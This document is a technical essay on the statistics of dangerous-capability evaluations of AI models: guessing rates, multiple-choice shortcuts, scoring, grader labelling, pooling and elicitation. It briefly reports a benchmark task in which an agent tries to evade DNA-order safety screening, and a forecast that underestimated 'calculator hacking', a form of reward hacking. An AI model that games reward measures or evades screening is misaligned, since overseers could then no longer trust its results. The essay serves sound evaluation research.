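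A program can sometimes check the parts of an answer. One task in SecureBio's ABC-Bench requires an agent, a model that works through a task using tools, to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that can later be rejoined. To succeed, an attempt must pass four separate checks. In Reflection's tests, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts. Four of the five failures involved the same requirement, a pattern that an overall pass rate would not show, and the fifth was a refusal. But the task has only ten target sequences, and the pass rate falls from 82% to 77% if two attempts that ran out of time are counted as failures.

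Each step needs a realistic starting point and its own check, so the work grows with the number of steps. The main threat to validity is that the evaluator has already divided up the task and told the model what to do next, and that planning may be the rare part of the skill. A model could pass every step and still be unable to connect them, or it could fail a step that it would have avoided by choosing its own route.

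### Items generated by programs and models

Once someone has written a template, a program can produce many items from it with little extra work. Laurent and colleagues had a biologist write 20 templates for questions about DNA and protein sequences, then expanded each into 20 variants with different sequences, giving 400 questions that programs can also grade. By contrast, their benchmark has only 14 tasks that require a complete plan for a cloning experiment (inserting a piece of DNA into another DNA molecule).

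The variants are not independent, as Qiu's results on mathematics templates suggested. If a rare skill matches only one template, all 20 of the evaluator's items come from that template. If the correlation between variants is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 20 variants give about as much information as two independent items.

A model can write more varied items than a template can. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and asked for multiple-choice questions. Each question was meant to have one answer that experts would know, and to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the abstract. The researchers could then ask each question with or without the abstract.

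The version with the abstract serves as a control. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. These models did well when they had the abstract, so they could understand the questions and use the answer format, and their poor scores without it probably reflect missing knowledge. Other models had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Those models struggled even when the abstract contained the answer. Such a failure shows that something is blocking the response, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

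A model can generate questions with little effort, but they may be flawed even when the prompt asks for good ones. The model may write a question that has two defensible answers or can be answered from general knowledge. It may also refuse to write about the hazard. The more specialised the skill, the more likely the model is to get its own answer key wrong, and experts then have to check every item. Checking is usually quicker than writing, so a small budget can still produce more items this way.

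Evaluators can also use generated tasks to look for skills that nobody thought to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model act as a scientist, inventing tasks and trying them on another model or on itself. This method is less useful for producing many independent items on one named skill, because the generating model chooses what to test.

### When the hard items run out

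Long and difficult tasks are the hardest items to produce. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length in skilled human working time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows 50% success. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and a report by The Decoder (May 2026). Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, only five have measured human times, and METR relies on estimates for the other 26.

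With so few long tasks, a small change in results shifts the estimate a lot. If a model solves three of the five longest tasks, an exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 15% to 95%. In May 2026, METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The estimated lengths add a separate error. If skilled people would need twelve hours for a task listed at eight, METR will place a model's success at the wrong point on the curve, and more model runs will not correct this. Having one person complete each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 208 hours of skilled work, and one person's time would still be a noisy measure of how long a task takes people in general.

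### How often a guess succeeds

Suppose that the twelve items in the running example are questions with four options and one right answer. A model without capability C gets each one right with probability g = 1/4. The evaluator wants a pass mark that such a model would reach no more than 5% of the time. The probability of at least t correct guesses out of 12 is

P(X ≥ t) = the sum, for x from t to 12, of (12 choose x) × g^x × (1 − g)^(12 − x)

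A guessing model gets six or more right 5.4% of the time, which is slightly too often. The pass mark is therefore seven, which a guessing model reaches 1.4% of the time.

The VCT uses a different format, in which the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement, and no others, from a list of four to ten. With five statements, a model that guesses at random on each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the item right. Such a model gets two or more of the twelve items right 5.2% of the time and three or more 0.5% of the time, so the pass mark is three.

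Now suppose the model has part of the skill. For each item, there is a 40% chance that it knows the answer, and otherwise it guesses. If k is the share of items it knows, its chance of success on each item is

k + (1 − k)g

That is 55% with four options and 42% with five statements. The model reaches the pass mark 53% of the time with four options and 93% with five statements. The evaluator would need about 23 four-option questions to detect it even 90% of the time.

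The table extends the calculation to weaker models and to open questions, where the model writes its own answer. For an open question, the equivalent of a lucky guess is a wrong answer that the grader marks as correct.

| Answer format | Lucky success per item | Pass mark out of 12 | Detected if the model knows 10% | Knows 20% | Knows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from four options | 25% | 7 | 6% | 16% | 53% |
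| Five statements, all must be right | 3.1% | 3 | 19% | 53% | 93% |
| Open answer, grader passes 1% of wrong answers | 1% | 2 | 38% | 75% | 98% |
| Open answer, grader passes no wrong answers | 0% | 1 | 72% | 93% | 99.8% |

The four-option test is nearly useless for detecting a model that can answer only one item in ten without guessing. The open-ended version would detect such a model most of the time if the grader were perfect.

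Repeated attempts increase the chance of solving an item by guessing if the evaluator counts it as solved whenever any attempt succeeds. With ten independent guesses, a model would solve a four-option item 94% of the time and a five-statement item 27% of the time. The effect would be smaller for a model that often repeats the same answer. Scoring one attempt, or the model's most frequent answer, is safer for multiple-choice items.

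### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

The calculation assumes that a model without the skill guesses blindly, but the options often contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right. Three models given the options without the questions scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the score expected from blind guessing. One of the three had a training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

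All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been independent, we would expect only about 179 such questions given their scores, so the models were probably using the same clues.

Such clues would weaken the test in the running example. If choosing the longest answer also worked 46% of the time there, a model with no knowledge could use that rule to reach the pass mark of seven 28% of the time. The evaluator would have to raise the mark to nine to return to the 5% level. A model that knew 40% of the items and used the rule on the others would then pass only 42% of the time.

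O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. Their comparison of a model trained on ordinary data with one trained on heavily filtered data shows the effect of the removal.

| Questions | Ordinary model | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 points |
| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 points |
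| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 points |

Both models did much better on the questions with shortcuts, so their scores on the full set overstate their knowledge. But those questions separated the two models by the widest margin. A model can sometimes reject an option without needing the question, because it knows the statement is false. Some of the 405 questions were probably also easy for a model that knew biology.

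The robust subset is better for estimating how much a model knows. For detecting a rare skill, though, deleting a third of the items is a large loss, and in the running example it would leave only eight. It makes more sense to rewrite the options so that they are similar in length and detail, and then repeat the options-only test.

Another remedy is to stop the model from comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues calculated the probability a model assigned to each of the four answers separately, corrected for length, and took the most probable as its choice. They had to drop 197 questions that could not be scored this way, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance, although they had scored above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions. This suggests that part of the remaining multiple-choice score came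 from test-taking tricks. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer.

A filtered model might also score badly because it has seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the ordinary model and a less heavily filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from another benchmark. Both gained only about 2 points on the robust subset, so unfamiliarity with the format had little effect on scores.

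### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

All-or-nothing scoring keeps the guessing rate low but discards partial skill. Two models could each judge 70% of the statements correctly in the five-statement version of the running example. The first, from the earlier calculation, judges every statement correctly in 40% of the items and guesses true or false at random in the rest. The second has partial skill on every item, with an independent 70% chance of judging each statement correctly, so its chance of getting all five right is 0.7^5, or 17%.

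The evaluator could instead count correct statements out of 60. A model guessing by coin toss gets 37 or more right just under 5% of the time, so 37 is the pass mark.

| Scoring | Detects the model that fully knows 40% of items | Detects the model that is right on 70% of statements |
|---|---|---|
| All five statements must be right | 93% | 33% |
| Count the correct statements | 85% | 94% |

Which model is more worrying depends on the threat. A person following a procedure needs every step to be right, so a model with a few complete answers may be more dangerous now. A model that knows a little about everything may be an early sign of what its successor will be able to do. Evaluators can record the answers to individual statements without extra testing and report both scores, although running both tests at the 5% level raises the overall chance of a false alarm. Counting statements also requires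 about as many false statements as true ones. Otherwise, a model that marks everything as true will appear to have some skill.

All-or-nothing scoring can make a modest difference look dramatic. Suppose a VCT question has seven statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right 21% of the time, which is about what the experts scored. Someone who is right on 91% of statements gets the whole question right 52% of the time, which matches Beam's score. So one score can be two and a half times another without reflecting two and a half times as much knowledge. These figures are only illustrative, because statements within a question are unlikely to be independent and the experts' individual answers may have followed a different pattern.

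Formatting problems can also cause a right answer to be scored as a failure. Reflection's prompt included a template for writing selections, and some models copied a dollar sign from it into their answers. The scoring software treated these clear selections as missing until Reflection removed the sign. Laurent and colleagues had a similar problem when they supplied sequences as files. GPT 5.2 Pro scored artificially low because its interface did not accept the right file types.

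A continuous score can detect partial skill before a model gives any complete answer. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how well 30 general benchmarks predict which of two training methods will produce the better large model. It found that comparisons were more reliable when they used the probability a model assigns to the correct text instead of whether its answer is correct. For a dangerous skill, a rising probability would be a useful warning, but it does not show that the model can do the task.

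Heineman and colleagues also found that some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's items compared models better than the full set. Evaluators should not trim a dangerous-capability test this way, because the method favours items whose scores vary widely across models relative to the noise. An item that every current model fails shows no such variation, yet it may be the first to reveal a new capability.

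Weighting items by difficulty carries a similar risk. Jin and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from which items it gets right and how hard those items are. Unlike plain accuracy, it provides a standard error for every estimate. But it summarises hazardous knowledge as a single level of ability. If a generally weak model solves one very hard item, that looks like luck, even if the model has learned a specialised skill. An evaluator looking for such skills should examine these surprising successes individually.

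### Open answers

An open question requires the model to produce the answer instead of recognising it, so Jin and colleagues treat a four-option score as an upper bound on what a model could recall unaided. Laurent and colleagues replaced most of the multiple-choice questions in their earlier benchmark, LAB-Bench, with open ones, and accuracy was 26% to 46% lower. They also made the tasks more realistic, for example by requiring models to find information in files, so the answer format accounts for only part of the drop.

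Open questions still allow guessing. When asked what went wrong in a protocol, a model tends to suggest several changes, one of which may be right. Laurent and colleagues therefore tell models to name a single important error. Without an instruction like this, the grader has to decide how many wrong suggestions should cancel out a right one.

Some problems have many correct answers, and a fixed answer key would miss most of them. In one group of tasks in *LABBench2*, the model must propose primers, short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch to be copied. A program simulates the copying reaction and checks whether the primers would work. This kind of check accepts good solutions that nobody expected, which makes it particularly useful for testing a rare skill. However, it is only as accurate as the simulation, and many laboratory skills have no adequate simulation.

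Rubrics can give less credit to unexpected solutions. In a second ABC-Bench task, which tests whether an agent can evade the safety screening of DNA orders, Beam often used approaches that the rubric did not cover. It received little or no credit for them and averaged 27.9%. Many of those approaches may well have been poor, since the screening often caught Beam even when it used one that the rubric covered. But an evaluator looking for a new capability would want an expert to read the unusual answers that scored zero.

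Refusals are easier to spot in open answers. On the VCT and the other tests that required an exact selection, Reflection did not separate refusals from wrong answers, so those scores may understate what the models know. On World-Class Biology, which uses open answers, Reflection found that Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving out the refusals raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. The higher figure may not reflect Beam's true ability either, because the questions it refused may have been easier or harder than the rest.

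The main drawback of open answers is grading. A single success on the twelve items is significant at the 5% level only if the grader passes fewer than about 1 wrong answer in 230. A model used as a grader is unlikely to be that reliable on specialised material, and showing that it is would take hundreds of expert-labelled wrong answers. But with only twelve items, an expert can read every answer the grader passes. Open questions are therefore the best choice when a program can check the result or an expert can confirm each success. Otherwise, select-all questions are much better than four-option ones, and they need no grader.

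## Categories, multiple labels and averages that hide a rare skill

Good test items reveal a rare skill only if their results are scored separately from the rest. In the running example, suppose a model gets about 60% of the 1,200 items right but none of the 12 that need capability C, which are all in one category. Its successor gets nine of the C items right and does as well as the first model on the rest. If each model attempts each item once, the scores change as follows.

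| Score | Change | Standard error of each model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite (1,200 items) | 0.75 points | 1.4 points |
| Category (100 items) | 9 points | 4.9 points |
| C items (12 items) | 75 points | at most 14 points |

The suite score moves by about half a standard error, which looks like noise. The category score moves by nearly two standard errors, but by only 1.3 when the noise in both models' scores is included. The change is clear on the C items, where all nine successes among the two models' 24 answers came from the new model. If the successes had fallen at random among those answers, this would happen about once in 5,900 times.

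Comparing the models item by item helps, because both answered the same questions. Suppose that, by chance, the new model passes 5% of the other items that the old one failed, and fails another 5% that the old one passed. The net change has a standard deviation of about 11 items across the suite, so nine extra successes are still too few to distinguish from chance. Within the category, the standard deviation is only about three items, so the nine successes stand out. But someone has to label the C items before the test, because an evaluator who looks for interesting subsets afterwards will find an impressive change in almost any suite.

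### Averages that disagree

A micro-average pools all the cases and calculates one rate, so large categories count for more. A macro-average calculates a rate for each category and then averages those rates, so every category counts equally. In the running example, the two averages are identical because the categories are the same size.

Micro- and macro-averages can differ a lot in real data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AISI paper on the statistics of evaluations, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Its micro-average is 78% and its macro-average is 66%, so it would pass a 70% threshold only on the micro-average.

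The same choice arises when an evaluator compares graders. Suppose two graders label the same 1,000 responses, of which 600 show skill A, 300 show skill B, and ten show capability C. All ten C responses also show A, and no response shows both A and B. The graders' only errors are missed labels, and each grader misses at most one per response. Per-class recall is recall calculated separately for each label. Exact match is the share of responses for which the grader gets every label right.

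| Measure | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for A | 95% | 90% |
| Recall for B | 90% | 85% |
| Recall for C | 20% | 90% |
| Micro-averaged recall | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Exact match | 93.2% | 89.4% |

An evaluator who relied on the micro-average or exact match would choose grader 1, which misses eight of the ten positives for C. The problem shows up in the macro-average here because there are only three labels. With 100 labels, a fall in recall from 90% to 20% on one of them would lower the macro-average by only 0.7 points. Reporting the recall for C itself, along with the number of positives it is based on, is therefore safer. The exact 95% intervals for the two graders' recall on C run from 2.5% to 56% and from 55% to 99.7%, so ten positives are barely enough to show even a difference this large.

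A high correlation across categories can also hide one category where the forecast is badly wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used past conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in 20 categories. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Yet the forecast for GPT-5.4 was worst for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. These are rates of misbehaviour, not capability.

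### One label or several

Multi-class labelling, which allows only one label per response, can hide a rare skill before anyone calculates an average. A response that shows capability C often shows a more common skill too, because specialised work relies on ordinary skills. If the grader chooses the common label for 60% of the C responses, its recall for C cannot exceed 40%, however well it recognises the skill.

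Suppose the new model solves nine of the C items, and each success has a 60% chance of losing its label. On average, 3.6 successes will keep their label. A decision rule that requires three different items to be recorded as solved would then miss the capability 23% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 100 would also take 748 trials with no recorded success, up from 299, because a true rate of 1% appears as 0.4%. This assumes the grader mislabels successes at random. If it always assigns the common label to a certain kind of response, more trials of that kind will not help.

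The easiest fix is to require the grader to choose C whenever C is present. The evaluator loses some labels for common skills, but this hardly matters. The rule works well for one rare skill, but if a response showed two, the grader would still be able to label only one of them.

Human labels have the same weakness. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that making raters choose one option loses information even if they make no mistakes. For example, ten experts might all see both C and a common skill in a response, but if each can give only one answer, seven might pick the common skill. The data would then look the same as if only three had seen any sign of C. Asking each expert to mark every label that applies avoids this.

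Multi-label grading may not solve the problem when the grader is a language model. Many evaluators ask the model to list all the labels that apply, and it writes them one after another. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities behind such lists and found that models tend to suppress all but one label at each step, and that fine-tuning strengthened this tendency. The paper focused on subjective tasks, so the effect may be smaller for technical skills, but a list with only one label is poor evidence that the grader assessed the others.

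*Koa-decision* (2026) reads the probabilities of all the labels in a single step instead of in sequence, after training the grader model to spread its probability over every label that applies. This preserves the evidence for a second label, but the probabilities still add up to 1. If the grader spreads them evenly, skill C gets 50% when one other skill is present and 25% when three others are, so a fixed threshold of 40% would catch C in the first case and miss it in the second.

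Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each label avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues used a separate grader prompt for each of their 20 categories and fixed the prompts before comparing the forecasts with real use. This method needs more grader calls. Ten attempts at each of 1,200 items produce 12,000 responses, so grading them for 12 labels would take 144,000 calls. An evaluator who cares mainly about C can ask only that question, which would take 12,000 calls.

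Separate questions also let evaluators tailor the instructions. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a different grading prompt for each of 314 risk categories, and a model drafted most of the prompts. Agreement between its grader and people had a kappa of 0.86. Another study that used a single prompt for all categories reported 0.69, though other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

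Each label then needs its own threshold, set using known positives. To show with 95% confidence that a grader's recall for one label is at least 90%, an evaluator needs 29 known positives, and the grader must catch them all. For 12 labels that makes 348 positives, which experts would have to find or write. More labels also mean more false alarms. If each of the 12 labels has a specificity of 99% and the errors are independent, a response that shows none of the skills receives at least one wrong label 11% of the time. For most suites, it makes sense to use the scarce positives for the few labels that could change a decision and accept rough thresholds for the others.

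### How fine the categories should be

Narrow categories keep a rare skill from being averaged with common ones, but they leave fewer items for each skill. The designs of two benchmarks of harmful requests show the same trade-off, although both benchmarks test refusal rather than capability.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the requests in ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found the datasets badly unbalanced. Self-harm, for example, had about a third as many requests as fraud. They therefore built *SORRY-Bench*, a balanced set of 440 requests with ten in each category. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts for its 314 categories, or about 18 each.

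The finer categories revealed differences that a single hate speech score would hide. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, while many were much more willing to write it about genetic information or occupation. But with 18 prompts per category, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and among 314 categories some will look unusual by chance.

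Such small categories are even weaker evidence that a capability is absent. If a capability test had ten items per category and a model failed all ten, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. With 18 items, the upper limit is 15%. Kaur's boundary between what a benchmark can and cannot certify also applies to each category separately, so a suite with thousands of prompts may still have too few in every category.

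The effective sample sizes are probably even smaller. Zeng and colleagues started with five to ten prompts per category and added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appeal to an authority. If the three versions of a prompt always gave the same result, 18 prompts would count as only six, and the limit would rise to 39%. Xie and colleagues likewise rewrote each of their requests in 20 ways, which gives 210 prompts per category but only ten underlying requests. Rewording affects whether a model refuses, but it seems less likely to change whether a model has a technical skill, so evaluators should not rely on variants to make up for missing items.

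Equal-sized categories are useful for comparing a model's behaviour across topics, but they make poor use of a limited number of test items when one skill is much more dangerous than the rest. An evaluator with 1,200 items could use 299 to test capability C, enough to rule out a 1% success rate if the items are independent, and divide the other 901 among the remaining skills.

Another option is to give each item several skill labels. With 1,200 items and 44 labels, the average skill has 27 items if each item has one label, and 82 if each has three. The gain in evidence is smaller than the gain in items, because a model may fail a three-skill item for lack of one of the other two skills. A failure is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill being measured. A success is still strong evidence that it has the skill, since the item required all three.

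Category scores can reveal a rare skill only if someone has defined a category that fits it. Zeng and colleagues took their categories, which fall into 45 groups, from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The broadest earlier benchmark they examined covered only 71% of those groups. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that AIR-Bench does not specify what risks might emerge outside such institutional frameworks. A new skill is unlikely to appear in a policy before anyone has seen it. Xie and colleagues partly addressed this problem by putting requests that fitted no other category into a leftover one, then having four people read them and revise the scheme. An evaluator could do the same with unexpected successes.

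### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each small category separately, which gives noisy results, and combining them all, which hides their differences. A hierarchical model assumes that the categories' true success rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and pulls each category's estimate towards the average. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES to do this, including for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. It can also fit a beta-binomial model to repeated attempts.

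*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives a simple version of the calculation. Let M be the average across categories, b the standard deviation of the true rates between categories, and s the standard error of one category's own score. The pooled estimate is

M + w × (own score − M), where w = b² / (b² + s²)

The weight w is close to 1 when a category has many items and close to 0 when it has few. Suppose an evaluator treats the 12 C items as their own category, with M at 60% and b at 10 points. For 12 items, s is about 14 points, so w is 1/3. The estimate is then 40% for the old model, which solved none of the items, and 65% for the new model, which solved nine. Pooling therefore shrinks the rise from 75 points to 25. The old model's estimate also fits its results poorly, since a model with a true rate of 40% would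 fail all 12 items only 0.2% of the time.

Pooling is more dangerous when the average is low. Suppose a model averages 5% across categories of very hard tasks, and its true rates vary by about 3 points. If it solves four of the 12 C items, its raw score is 33%, but the pooled estimate is about 10%. The raw score is above the 25% that Luettgau and colleagues use as an example of a threshold for concern, while the pooled estimate is well below it.

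The result depends heavily on b, which is hard to estimate from a few small categories. In the coding and reasoning example, the HiBayES prior favours a spread of around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, which is about 2.4 points for a model that scores 60%. With thousands of items, that did little harm, and the estimates stayed at 47% and 84%. If b stayed that small for the 12 C items, w would be about 0.03, and the estimates for the old and new models would be 58% and 60%. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative and recommend checking what they imply before fitting the model. For a rare skill, that check should include a simulated category in which the model suddenly succeeds.

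However, *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that shrinking estimates towards the average lowers their mean squared error when the assumptions hold. With w at 1/3, the error falls by two thirds. But this reduction is an average over all categories, and people looking for a dangerous skill care about the exceptional category. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) warns that methods chosen for their overall accuracy may lead to inaccurate decisions about individual cases. In medicine, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) predicts more bias for subgroups of patients whose response differs from the average.

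Pooling depends on exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, nobody has a reason to expect one category to differ from the others. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of methods for clinical trials, reports that pooling can produce biased estimates, lost power or too many false positives when this assumption fails. The assumption is doubtful for capability C, which the evaluator singled out because a model might acquire it independently of its general ability.

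A different prior, the regularised horseshoe, can reduce the problem. It pulls most estimates strongly towards the average but lets a few stay far from it when the data support that. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) explains that exchangeability then mainly means being uncertain which differences are real, and does not require the real ones to be similar in size. This is much closer to what evaluators believe about rare skills. With only a dozen items, though, a modest signal may still be too weak to keep an estimate away from the average.

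Researchers already use pooling in tests of dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who used language models with novices who used the internet alone on five tasks. The researchers fitted some statistical models that treated the tasks independently and others that partially pooled them, then chose a pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fit. This criterion suits the data as a whole but gives little weight to a single unusual task. They also analysed how far participants got in each task separately, which lets readers spot such a task. For a rare skill, evaluators should publish the raw count beside any pooled estimate and base the alarm on the raw count.

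### Testing many capabilities at once

Evaluators usually test for more than one dangerous capability, and each additional test adds a chance of error. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 1 in 100 on each of 12 capabilities, and evaluators certify that the rate is lower if the model fails all 299 independent trials for that capability. Each test then has a 5% chance of producing a wrong certification, and the chance of at least one across all 12 tests is about 46%.

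Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections for this, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. Each of the 12 tests must then meet a level of 0.42%. If no trial succeeds, that takes 546 trials per capability, or 6,552 in total, compared with 3,588 without the correction.

The evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests to make the single claim that all 12 rates are below 1 in 100. If any capability's rate is at or above that threshold, the evaluator makes a false claim only if that capability's test passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 11 tests to pass too can only lower that chance. So 299 trials per capability are enough, provided every test passes.

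That proviso is hard to meet. If all 12 true rates were 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the threshold, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one success in the 3,588 trials, and the joint claim would fail. The evaluator can't drop the capability that failed and certify the other 11 at the same confidence level, because those would be separate claims chosen after seeing the results, and they need a correction. The evaluator therefore has to choose between one joint claim and 12 separate ones before the test.

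Corrections for multiple comparisons make it harder to raise an alarm when evaluators are looking for a dangerous capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict corrections "can hide real risks". The paper is about uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that people gain by using a model. Because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than a false alarm, it recommends using lenient corrections and reporting both the corrected and uncorrected results. It also recommends studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time.

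A more lenient pass mark makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 capabilities with 12 items each, using the five-statement format, in which a guess succeeds 1 time in 32. The table compares three pass marks for a model that knows 20% of the items for one capability. It also gives the chance of a false alarm for a model that has none of the 12 capabilities.

| Pass mark out of 12 | Detects the partial skill | At least one false alarm in 12 tests |
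|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 53% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.5% |

A strict Bonferroni correction requires a pass mark of four, because the error rate at three is 0.54%, slightly above the permitted 0.42%. Raising the mark from three to four cuts detection from 53% to 28%. A pass mark of two catches most partial skills, but nearly half of harmless models would trigger an alarm, and developers might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

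A second test on new items gives a better balance. Suppose that two successes out of 12 trigger a follow-up with 24 new items, and the evaluator raises an alarm only if the model solves at least three of the new items. This detects the partial skill 74% of the time, with a 2.4% chance of any false alarm. For a harmless model, the follow-ups would use about 15 extra items on average. Someone has to write 24 new items for each capability that triggers a follow-up, which may be the hardest part.

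Luettgau and colleagues say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Its pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme results towards the average. But it pulls real signals in the same way, so it also makes the evaluator more likely to miss a capability, much as a strict correction does.

Vaccaro and colleagues are right to accept a lenient correction for alarms, but it should not be used for safety claims. They recommend equivalence tests, which require evidence that an effect lies within limits set in advance, before anyone treats a non-significant result as reassuring. When an evaluator makes 12 separate safety claims, a lenient correction raises the chance of certifying a dangerous model. The same evaluation can therefore reasonably use a loose standard for raising an alarm about capability C and a strict one for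 declaring it absent.

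## Drawing out a capability that seldom shows

A model that fails all 12 items needing capability C may have failed because of how the evaluator ran it. UK AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit. An evaluator who ran only the sixth task and kept the limit would have underrated the model.

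After a null result, it makes sense to try the easy changes first and leave fine-tuning until last, because fine-tuning alters the model under test.

| Method | Main cost | What it can wrongly create | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | Skilled staff time | A success that the hint or tool supplied | Skills that need a long run |
| More attempts | Computing and grading, in proportion to the attempts | Lucky guesses and grading errors | Solutions too long for any one attempt |
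| Longer budgets | Computing, and days of waiting | Successes from flaws in the test | Skills where the model cannot check its own work |
| Credit for partial steps | Expert time to define the steps | Progress on common steps that looks like the rare skill | A skill that lies beyond a step the model cannot pass |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Access to training, and expert-written examples | A skill the model did not have before | Skills that nobody can demonstrate |

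### Prompts and tools

Better scaffolding accounted for much of GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows, described earlier. Sometimes simply rerunning a task is enough. When AISI tested open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI reran those tasks until it had a real attempt to score. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered the model's reverse engineering score in particular.

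Searching through prompts also produces false successes. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on each of the 12 C items, and the grader passes 1% of wrong answers. A model without the skill then has a 91% chance of appearing to succeed at least once. The evaluator should choose the best prompt using some of the items and test it on others.

A model can also learn from its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with only part of a skill might pick up the rest from material in the prompt, and that this is hard to predict. If a model succeeds after an evaluator pastes in a manual, it can use the manual, but it may not have known the material already. Its success is still worrying if an attacker could find the same manual.

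### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an unbiased estimator for it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If c of n attempts succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and k = 10, it equals (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 0.81, so pass@10 is 19%.

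A more obvious method is to put the observed success rate of 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 10 this gives 18%, close to the unbiased estimate, but at k = 50 it gives 64% where the unbiased estimator gives 75%. Both methods are imprecise here. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.24% to 7.0%, which puts pass@10 between 2.4% and 52%. The unbiased estimator also cannot be used for k larger than the number of attempts already made. At k = 100 it returns 100% for any item with at least one success, and forecasts for millions of queries need the methods in a later section.

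Evaluators should calculate pass@k for each item and then average the results. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of the 12 C items and succeeds 24 times, always on the same item. Pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 2% and a pass@10 of about 18%. Averaging across items gives the correct figure of 8%, because the model nearly always solves one item within ten attempts and never solves the other eleven.

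Some evaluators report how many items a model solved at least once. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in one suite at least once. Such a count depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of the 12 C items on any attempt would solve about five of them at least once in ten attempts each, and nearly all in 100.

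For an attacker, pass@k is the right measure only if they can recognise the successful attempt. An attacker who wants working software can run each version to see whether it works, but one following a laboratory procedure may need weeks to discover that it was wrong, and so would care more about how often the first answer is right.

### When a rare success counts

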